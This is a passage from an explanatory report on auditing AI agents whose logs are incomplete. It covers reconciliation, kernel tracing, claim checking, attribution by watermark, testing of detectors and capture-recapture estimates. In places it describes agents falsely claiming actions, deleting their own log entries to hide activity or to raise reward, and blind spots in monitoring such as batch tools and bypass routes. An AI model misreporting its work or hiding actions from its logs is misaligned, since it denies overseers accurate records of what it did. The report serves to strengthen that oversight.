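
The fourth email in Zhao's teaching example shows how much reconciliation can establish. Zhao made up the records, and no agent ran. The firm's policy requires a person to approve a grant naming the recipient and the attachment before the agent emails a document to anyone outside the firm.

For March 2026, the agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments sent to outside addresses. The mail gateway's log shows four such deliveries from the agent's account, so at least one has no matching entry in the agent's log.

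If the gateway's log is accurate, the fourth delivery was an email that left the firm from the agent's account without an entry in the agent's log. A person may have used the same account, so this doesn't prove that the agent sent it. The authorization server has no grant matching the email, but that doesn't identify the sender either. Zhao therefore treats the case as undecidable.

The field that would settle who sent it is the client identifier, which shows which program handed the message to the gateway:

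- If it identifies the agent's program, the agent sent an email that its log doesn't contain. If the grant log is also complete, the email broke the policy, and the firm can no longer say that all of the agent's emails complied.
- If it identifies an employee's mail program, the email is outside the scope, and the agent's log may be complete after all.

The identifier wouldn't show whether the agent bypassed the log or the log lost the entry, but a gap in the harness's sequence numbers would point to a lost entry. The identifier also has to be hard to fake, so the gateway should take it from a credential that only one program holds, not from a name the program supplies. Giving the agent a mail account nobody else can use would serve the same purpose more simply.

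### Inspecting what changed

When nobody keeps a second log, the auditor can inspect the affected system after the agent has finished and list what changed. This list is called an end-state record. For the shop's order database, the auditor saves a copy before the session, compares it with the database afterwards, and looks for an execution record that explains each difference. An unexplained difference was caused by either an unrecorded action by the agent or somebody else. This method can find a change however the agent made it, as long as the change is still there when the auditor makes the comparison.

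Comparing database states misses reads, which change nothing, and changes that a later action reversed or overwrote. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* measured this on sessions in which later tasks deliberately corrected or deleted earlier work. The end state had no trace of 38% to 41% of the actions, depending on which models had produced the sessions. Early actions were the most likely to disappear. In the main set of runs, 44% of the actions from the first fifth of a session left a trace in the end state, compared with 81% of those from the last fifth. The shop should therefore compare its database after every session rather than once a month.

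*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes 62 trials in which untrusted code ran. In 10 of them, the final state of the files did not reveal this, but an outside monitor had recorded it.

The end state usually contains no call ids, so the auditor must match each change to the record of a call that would have produced it. If the agent sets an order's status to "refunded" twice, the database looks the same as if the agent had set it once.

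### Tracing the operating system

Monitoring programs in the operating system can record actions even where no developer added logging. The kernel, the core of the operating system, handles requests to start programs, open files and connect to other computers. On Linux, a feature called eBPF lets small monitoring programs run inside the kernel and log these requests.

In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) used such a sensor to measure how many of an agent's actions are checked by a control, which is a component, such as a gateway, that decides whether an action may go ahead. They tested eight system layouts, from a harness with no control to a control inside the kernel. In each run, a program replayed the same 15 actions through the harness without a live model, so that every layout faced identical behaviour. They then compared the control's decision records with the kernel sensor's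 log. Any action in the log without a matching decision was one the control had missed.

One layout combined the harness's own permission checks with a gateway. It checked all seven tool calls among the 15 actions and none of the other eight. The kernel-level control checked none of the tool calls but seven of the other eight actions, allowing six and denying one. Each layout therefore checked 47% of the actions, and the two together would have checked 14 of the 15. Toyoda and colleagues did not run this combination, but they recommend pairing checks in the harness with monitoring in the kernel.

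The kernel-level result partly reflects the product the researchers tested, which monitors only some kinds of kernel event. Another control at that level could in principle check more. The 15 actions also represent only four of the 15 kinds the researchers identified, so their predictions for the other 11 rest on analysis alone. The counts stayed the same when they tried a second harness in one layout and when they compared two types of processor in five layouts. "Checked" means only that the control assessed the action, whether or not it made the right decision.

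Kernel tracing is better at showing that something happened than at showing what it was. A trace might show that the harness connected to the payment company at 14:03:09, but not whether it requested a refund or looked one up. The trace contains no tool names or message contents, and it includes activity from unrelated programs on the same machine. Toyoda and colleagues could link events to actions because they had fixed each action's target in advance. The shop's auditor would have to compare the trace's times and addresses with the gateway's log, and investigate any connection to the payment company missing from that log.

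### Checking the agent's story

A session narrative is weak evidence, but the organization already has it. An auditor can compare it with the execution records to find actions it describes that have no record, and recorded actions that it omits.

The auditor can also start from the agent's narrative and look for a recorded call behind each action it claims. When an agent announced a new pull request and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found no command behind it, the most likely explanation was a false claim, but a missing record would look the same. If the shop's agent says it issued a refund and the log has no such call, somebody should ask the payment company before concluding that the agent made it up.

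*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) uses a simple form of this check. It flags a session as fabricated if the logs contain no tool output but the final answer asserts an action or result that would have needed a tool. Refusals and statements of intent don't count. The check works only when the agent received nothing from any tool, so it would miss a case where the shop's agent looked up the order and then falsely claimed to have issued the refund.

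Checking claims one by one takes more judgement. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a program that uses a language model to compare each claim with the session's records, guided by a list of common reporting errors. On 419 reports, its macro-F1 was 93%, a score that penalises both misses and false alarms and gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when the researchers simply asked it to find unfaithful claims.

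The model that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used to check claims against logs differed from hand coding mainly by being too lenient. It accepted 66 of 99 sampled claims, while a person reading the same logs accepted 36. Even a perfect checker would reject a true claim if the record of the call it describes were missing from the log.

About 5% of the agent claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted are about what the agent did not do. Their matching rule accepts "I did not modify the config" if no log entry involves that file. An auditor can rely on this result only if the log is complete.

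Checking whether each recorded call appears in the agent's narrative can't reveal an unrecorded action. It can reveal actions that the agent never mentioned, but narratives mention so few actions that nearly every call would be flagged. The auditor should therefore check only calls with serious consequences. Of the 355,942 calls that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed, 1,148 (0.3%) matched their pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. That is about one for every five sessions, few enough for a person to review.

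### When only the text survives

If the logs are gone, an auditor may have nothing but a document that several agents wrote together. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose a way to recover who wrote which part, called implicit execution tracing. It has to be in place before the agents write anything:

1. Each agent has its own secret key. As the agent generates text, software slightly shifts the probabilities of its next tokens (words or parts of words) in a pattern that depends on the key.
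2. The auditor later scores every token in the document against every agent's key.
3. The auditor averages the scores over a sliding window and looks for places where the leading agent changes. These become the boundaries between segments.
4. Each segment goes to the agent whose key fits it best.

In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. The overlap between recovered and true segments was 0.814 to 0.843, where 1 is perfect. Two ordinary language models, guessing from the text alone, assigned less than a third of tokens correctly. The hidden pattern had no significant effect on the agents' accuracy on arithmetic and school maths problems.

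This is much weaker than recovering tool calls. Suppose the shop uses one agent to write to customers and another to issue refunds. The method could show which of them wrote "I refunded the customer", but not whether the refund happened, because the sentence would have the same pattern either way. A refund that neither agent mentioned would leave nothing to analyse. The order of the segments in the document may also differ from the order in which the agents acted.

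Knowing which agent wrote what doesn't reliably identify which one made a mistake, either. When records of failed tasks included agents' names, the researchers' method helped a model identify the responsible agent in 33% to 54% of cases. When the researchers removed the names, the model identified the agent in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases with the method and 4.2% or less without it.

For the method to work, every agent must use the software, the auditor needs a registry of the keys, and somebody must be able to adjust the model's token probabilities, which customers of a hosted model usually can't do. Heavy rewriting gradually erases the pattern, and the researchers did not test agents that try to remove or forge it. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues say that this kind of recovery is "not a substitute for good logging" and can't check policies or repair altered records.

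### Testing a detector

A detector that reports nothing may have examined a complete log, or it may be broken. The shop can find out by performing actions it knows about and removing their records:

1. A tester issues twenty small refunds to the shop's own test cards and keeps a list that the person running the detector can't see.
2. The tester removes ten of the entries in different ways: single entries, several in a row, and the last entries of a session. For some, the tester switches off logging before the refund, so that no entry ever exists.
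3. The tester rebuilds the hash chain and signs the shortened log again. Otherwise the detector might notice only the broken chain, which a refund that nobody recorded would never cause.
4. Somebody runs the detector, using rules fixed in advance, and the tester counts the missing entries it found and the intact ones it flagged.

Zhao proposes a similar test, which nobody had run when Zhao described it. It would also delete individual fields, or the whole independent record, to check whether the detector correctly returns "undecidable" once the evidence is gone. These cases are useful because a detector that always identifies a culprit would score well on a test that counted only the removals it found.

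Removing ten entries is enough to expose a broken detector but not to establish a low miss rate. If the detector finds all ten, its long-run miss rate for such entries could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If it finds 100 out of 100, that limit falls to 3%.

Studies should report results separately for each kind of change, because an average can hide a weakness in detecting one of them. In the main test by Dai and colleagues on unfamiliar records, the comparison found 43 of 44 omissions and all 28 altered passages, but only 38 of 43 invented passages. They later applied fixed rules to two more harnesses and found 52 of 56 alterations, with no false reports of added content in 56 unaltered records.

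A low false-alarm rate can also mean that the rules are too loose to flag anything. To rule this out, Dai and colleagues compared 199 unaltered records with the ledger from a different session, and the check flagged every one. The shop could do the same by comparing November's log with October's payment records. Every refund should then be flagged as a mismatch.

A detector that passed its test in March may have stopped working by June. Before each guardscope measurement, the test program attempts an action that the control must refuse, and it continues only after the refusal appears in the control's records. The shop could run a similar check each day by issuing a one-cent test refund with logging switched off and checking that reconciliation reports the refund.

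These tests cover only the kinds of loss the tester thought of. They should also include at least one refund whose entry the tester removes from the test copies of both logs. Reconciliation should not find it, and if the detector reports it, the detector has access to information a real auditor wouldn't have.

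## Can unrecorded actions be counted when every log is incomplete?

Reconciliation can't find a refund that is missing from both logs, but it does show how many refunds each log missed that the other recorded. Capture-recapture, a statistical method, uses those counts to estimate how many refunds both logs missed. It can't identify the missing refunds, and it depends on an assumption that can't be confirmed from the logs.

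### From fish to tool calls

Suppose an ecologist catches 10 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. The next day she catches 20 fish, 4 of them marked. A fifth of the second catch is marked, so the 10 marked fish are probably about a fifth of the lake's population, which makes about 50 fish. *A mark and recapture perspective on vaccination touchpoints* introduces mark and recapture with this example. The method dates from a study of plaice in the 1890s.

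In capture-recapture, two incomplete lists can replace the two catches. Software engineers have used the method since 1992 to estimate how many defects an inspection missed, treating each inspector's findings as one list, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026).

Caio Theodoro applies it to agents in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*. One list is the end-state record. The other is telemetry, meaning the records that programs send to storage while the calls run. The estimate is

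missing = (seen only in the end state) × (seen only in telemetry) / (seen in both).

Suppose the shop's agent spends a day editing orders and sending messages. Afterwards, 120 of its actions appear in both lists. Another 80 appear only in telemetry, because later edits overwrote them, and 12 appear only in the end state, because telemetry lost their entries. Then

missing = 12 × 80 / 120 = 8,

and the 212 actions that somebody can see become an estimated total of 220.

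The reasoning is the same as with the fish. Telemetry contains 200 actions, and the end state shows 120 of them, or 60%. The end state also shows 12 actions that telemetry lost. If those 12 are likewise 60% of the actions telemetry lost, then telemetry lost 20 in total, and 8 of them are in neither list.

That "if" is the independence assumption. An action that telemetry lost must be just as likely to show up in the end state as one that telemetry kept. The answer changes a good deal when this is false:

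| Share of telemetry's lost actions that the end state shows | Actions telemetry lost | Actions in neither list | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30 | 18 | 230 |
| 60%, as assumed | 20 | 8 | 220 |
| 80% | 15 | 3 | 215 |

All three rows fit the observed counts of 12, 80 and 120 equally well, so the counts can't show which row is right. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, point out that every estimate of this kind needs an untestable assumption, and that models with identical fits can give arbitrarily different totals. They advise producing no estimate if nothing about the setting justifies the assumption. Zhao's proof about two histories with one log involves the same problem, and capture-recapture can resolve it only by assuming something about the unrecorded actions.

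### When one list feeds another

The assumption most often fails because the lists depend on each other. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* gives the example of hospital doctors who code a diagnosis and are often also responsible for notifying the other registers. The same cases then tend to appear in both lists, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate of missing cases too low. If an entry in one list makes an entry in the other less likely, the estimate is too high.

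*Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) shows how serious this problem can be. The study used English lists of problem drug users who were in treatment, arrested for possession, or on probation, which together named 192,551 people. Four models fitted the lists perfectly, but their estimated totals ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. The police and probation services refer people to treatment, so some names had passed from one list to another. The paper compares this to setting aside some fish from the first net and counting them in the second catch. The same problem would arise in the shop if the gateway filled gaps in its log by copying entries from the harness, because the copies would be mistaken for independent records of the same calls.

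One remedy is to merge the dependent lists. Carter, Williams and colleagues (2011), in *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines*, collected deaths from civil registries, health centres and churches. The registries and health centres passed certificates to each other, so the researchers combined them into one official list of 6,696 deaths. The churches had 6,621, and the two lists shared 5,242. The formula gives

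1,454 × 1,379 / 5,242 = 382 unrecorded deaths.

When Carter and colleagues kept the three lists separate and tried eight models of how the lists might depend on each other, the estimates ranged from 62 to 908. The model that fit the data best gave the highest number. The researchers considered how each office worked as well as model fit, and estimated that 5% to 10% of all deaths were unrecorded.

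### A test with real losses

Theodoro also merges two lists, the telemetry logs, because one outage can affect both. In the main experiment, two programs with no shared numbering replayed recorded agent sessions. One sent its calls through an open-source gateway, and the other sent them straight to the tool server. The programs making the calls produced one telemetry log, and the components receiving them produced the other. A relay, a program that forwards entries to storage, carried each log. A separate ledger counted every action, but the estimator did not use it.

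In 300 of the 420 planned runs, each about two minutes long, Theodoro killed both relays at once and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. The software ran with its default settings and lost log entries without any code written to drop them, as it might in a real outage. On average, the callers' log missed 19% of the actions and the receivers' log missed 30%. The end state filled some of these gaps, but 6.8% of actions, or about 23 of the 332 in an average run, were in no log at all.

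Theodoro named one estimator and one pass mark before the runs. The estimator gives a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true count in 95% of repetitions. The interval contained the true count in 269 of the 277 usable runs, or 97%. The estimate was typically off by about 4 actions, but the intervals were typically 32 actions wide, which is more than the number missing. An auditor could learn from one of these intervals that a couple of dozen actions were probably missing, but could not reliably tell 20 from 25.

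The other 23 runs had broken rules set in advance, for instance because a call went out more than a quarter of a second late. If all 23 count as failures, the result is 269 of 300, or 90%. To pass, the whole margin of error had to be at or above 90%. It runs from 86% to 93%, so the paper reports the result as "not shown".

Excluding these runs probably didn't hide a weakness in the estimator. Most of the problems came from the laptop, which sometimes went to sleep and once ran low on battery. Runs with no outage were also late during the low-battery period. Twenty of the 23 excluded runs left a full record, and the interval contained the true count in 19 of those. That would bring the total to 288 of 300, but Theodoro did this rescoring after seeing the results, so it explains the exclusions but doesn't replace the test.

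The totals for the 277 runs show why the method worked. There were 46,294 actions in both lists, 30,323 only in telemetry and 9,223 only in the end state, so the formula gives

9,223 × 30,323 / 46,294 = 6,041 missing actions.

According to the ledger, 6,252 actions were missing. The end state contained 59.6% of the actions that telemetry had lost and 60.4% of the others, so the independence assumption was almost exactly right on average. It was less accurate in individual runs, but those errors partly cancelled out in the total.

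### What the end-state record contributes

Without the end state, the estimate compared the two telemetry logs with each other, and its interval contained the true count in only 10 of the 277 runs. Together the logs missed an average of 56 actions per run, and the estimate added back fewer than two of them.

Both logs failed at the same time, so actions during the outage were usually missing from both, while many of the actions outside it were in both. This large overlap made the logs look nearly complete. The end state was useful because a relay outage couldn't affect it, though it missed actions that later work had overwritten or undone.

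Theodoro deliberately killed both relays together, so the result is worse than it would be for two logs whose relays fail separately. But many operators send all their logs through one collector, and a second log adds little to the estimate if it disappears whenever the first one does.

### Would a counter do better?

The simplest alternative is to have a trusted component number every action. If somebody can read its latest number, that number is the exact total. If the numbers survive only on the entries that reached storage, the auditor has to count the gaps between entries and guess how many are missing after the last stored one.

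In the live test, the range estimated from such gaps included the true count in 34 of 277 runs, and the estimate was typically off by about 14 actions. Capture-recapture came closer to the true count in 223 runs, though the comparison somewhat favored it because it could use the end state and the gap count couldn't. Theodoro then replaced the gap estimate with the larger of the gap count and the number of distinct actions that appeared in at least one list. Capture-recapture still came closer in 219 runs.

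Simulations give a better idea of when to prefer the counter. Here the counter numbered each action at the gateway, and the figures show how often each method's 95% interval held the true count:

| Kind of loss | Counter | Capture-recapture |
|---|---|---|
| Entries lost one at a time | 94% | 95% |
| A fifth more loss among actions that the end state can't show | 95% | 25% |
| All three logs of a session share one loss rate | 48% | 19% |
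| Entries lost in blocks of 12 | 0% | 57% |
| 5% of actions bypass the gateway | 0.2% | 93% |

When entries were lost one at a time, both methods worked, but the counter's interval was about a third narrower. The counter is therefore the better method if it numbers every action and losses are scattered. It fails badly when a block of entries disappears or an agent acts through a route the counter doesn't cover. Both problems are realistic, as the outages and the PocketOS deletion showed. Storing the counter's latest value where a log outage wouldn't affect it would easily fix the first problem, but not the second.

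### Failures that don't show

The simulations come from four earlier studies, in which a live agent worked through queues of tickets and every log was complete. Theodoro then removed entries by various rules, repeated this hundreds or thousands of times, and compared the estimates with the true count. The pass mark was again 90%. These studies used a slightly different estimator, which chose among several models of how the logs might depend on each other. In each failure described below, the estimate looked ordinary.

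The first problem is inexact matching. When the software matched records by what an action did, the interval contained the true count 89.3% of the time for back-office tickets about customers and orders, but 40.1% for infrastructure tickets. With a perfect identifier, which no real auditor has, the rates were 94.8% and 94.6%. A call id from the harness was enough for the back-office tickets (94.6%) but not for the infrastructure ones (85.9%), because the end-state record contains no call ids.

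A few matching errors can change the estimate a lot. If the shop fails to match 20 of its 120 pairs, those actions count twice, and the estimated total rises from 220 to 264. If it wrongly matches 10 extra pairs, the total falls to 203. *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu, 2024) describes the same two biases in official statistics, where clerks link people by names and birth dates. Clerks can measure the errors by checking a sample of pairs by hand. The shop could do this too, but it is expensive.

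Entries for actions that never happened cause a related error. Ecologists call these "ghosts", after animals that appear in survey data only because a laboratory misread a genetic sample. Ghosts are never recaptured, so they inflate the population estimate. Takamatsu and colleagues found ghosts while helping to prune the computer-checked proof of the Riemann Hypothesis released in November 2026. They searched the proof's text for places where one file used another's results, and about 18% of the matches were false. Combining this search with a complete index gave an estimate 1.22 times the true number. In an agent's log, an intent entry for a call that never ran would be a ghost. If the shop's telemetry contained 20 of them, the estimated total would rise from 220 to 242, so the shop should find out whether the calls behind its unmatched intents ran before estimating the total.

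Batch tools cause the second failure. When Theodoro gave the agent a batch tool that no log itemised, the interval contained the true count in 75.9% of repetitions. Theodoro had predicted that the agent would use the tool for 5% to 30% of its actions, but it did so for 86%. When each scripted action had its own record, the rate recovered to 94.9%. Itemising is enough only if the records don't disappear together. When a log dropped all of a script's records at once, the rate was 46.9%, compared with 95.2% when the same records went missing one by one.

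The third failure is the most worrying because a small increase in loss can cause it. When Theodoro raised the loss rate by a tenth for actions that the end state couldn't show, the success rate fell to 64.7%. Raising it by a fifth cut the success rate to 18.7%. (The table above has 25% for the same loss because it comes from a different set of random draws.) The intervals were barely wider than before, so an auditor couldn't have detected the problem from the output. With four-fifths more loss, the success rate rose back to 90.7%, but only because the average interval had grown from 39 actions to about 1,900, which is too wide to be useful.

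This could easily happen by accident. Suppose the shop's logging software drops unusually long entries, and the agent's longest calls are draft replies that it later rewrites. Both the telemetry and the end state would then tend to miss the drafts, so the estimate would be too low.

The fourth failure occurs when entries are lost in blocks. When 12 consecutive actions disappeared together, the interval contained the true count 55.9% of the time for back-office tickets. The interval is too narrow because the formula treats each lost entry as separate evidence, although one outage that removes 12 entries is closer to a single event. Basing the interval on how much losses vary between sessions raised the rate to 95.2% but made the interval two and a half to three times as wide. The live test used this correction. The correction doesn't help when every log records a whole session badly, since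 the wider interval then contained the true count at most half the time.

### Six questions for a design review

Theodoro draws six conditions from these results. An operator has to check them by examining how the system works, because the estimate looks much the same whether or not they hold.

| Condition | Question for the review |
|---|---|
| No counter can be read | Does any component already number or list every action in scope? If so, why not use that? |
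| Records are linked exactly | Does ordinary software give each call an id that the model can't change, and how will we match end-state changes that have no id? |
| At least two logs itemise every route, and neither loses a batch as one | For each way the agent can act, which two logs have one record per action, and can a script's records vanish together? |
| One witness is of another kind | Which record would survive an outage of all our logging, and does it miss actions for a different reason? |
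| That witness sees the actions the logs lose together as well as it sees the rest | Is an action that our logs drop just as likely to leave a lasting change as any other? |
| The interval allows for loss in blocks | If an outage removes a run of entries, does the margin of error get wider? |

For refunds, the shop can stop at the first question, because the payment company lists every refund. The shop should check its log against that list instead of using statistics to estimate how many refunds went unrecorded. Statistical estimates are better suited to draft replies and order edits, which no outside company lists.

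The third question is the easiest to get wrong. For example, a list drawn up at PocketOS would probably have left out the route its agent took. Theodoro provides a small program that reads an operator's description of the logs and runs checks, such as whether they all arrive through one pipeline, but it can't check whether the description is true.

The shop may be unable to answer the fifth question confidently, in which case Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues advise publishing no estimate. It could still report the 212 actions it can see as a minimum, and show how the total changes under different assumptions, as in the table with 215, 220 and 230.

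### How much weight can the live test bear?

The evidence comes from one experiment on one laptop, with one kind of outage in each condition. Theodoro designed the tasks, wrote the estimator with the help of an AI coding assistant, and chose it after a pilot on the same equipment. Theodoro also registered the plan in advance and predicted in it that the main test would fail, which both guard against choosing a flattering analysis afterwards. Neither can show that the method would work in someone else's system.

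The runs also overlap. Each one replayed 24 sessions from a pool of 72, so any two runs from the same pool shared 8 sessions on average, and the 277 runs contain less information than 277 independent ones would. Theodoro estimates that they are equivalent to about 95 independent runs, which would still be enough to pass. Fewer than about 68 would not be enough, and the data can't rule that out. A better test would use new sessions for every run.

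Another drawback of replaying sessions is that a replayed model continues even after losing contact with a tool, whereas a live model might try again or look for another method.

The timing of the sessions probably made the result look better than it otherwise would have. As the previous section described, early actions are much less likely than late ones to survive into the end state. In the live test, sessions started at different times, so each outage hit some near their beginning and others near their end, and the differences roughly cancelled. If all the shop's agents started work at nine o'clock and the logs failed at five past, the missing records would mostly be of early actions. Theodoro calculates that the estimate could then be too low by about a third of an action for every action the telemetry lost. An outage near the end of every session would make the estimate too high, by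 somewhat more than a third of an action per lost action.

Deliberate concealment is the largest gap. Nothing in the live test removed a record on purpose. In one of the earlier studies, a prompt told the agent how its actions would be counted and asked it to keep the count low. The agent used no scripts in about half of these sessions and found no new way to act unseen in any of them. But it had only one session to try, and the prompt didn't mention that scripts were a blind spot. Theodoro cites work by Qin and colleagues in which agents deleted entries from their own logs when asked to, and without being asked when this raised their reward.

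An agent that hides selected actions breaks the independence assumption. Suppose it makes five extra changes to orders, deletes their log entries and reverses the changes. The shop still counts 12, 80 and 120 and estimates a total of 220, although the true number has risen by at least five.
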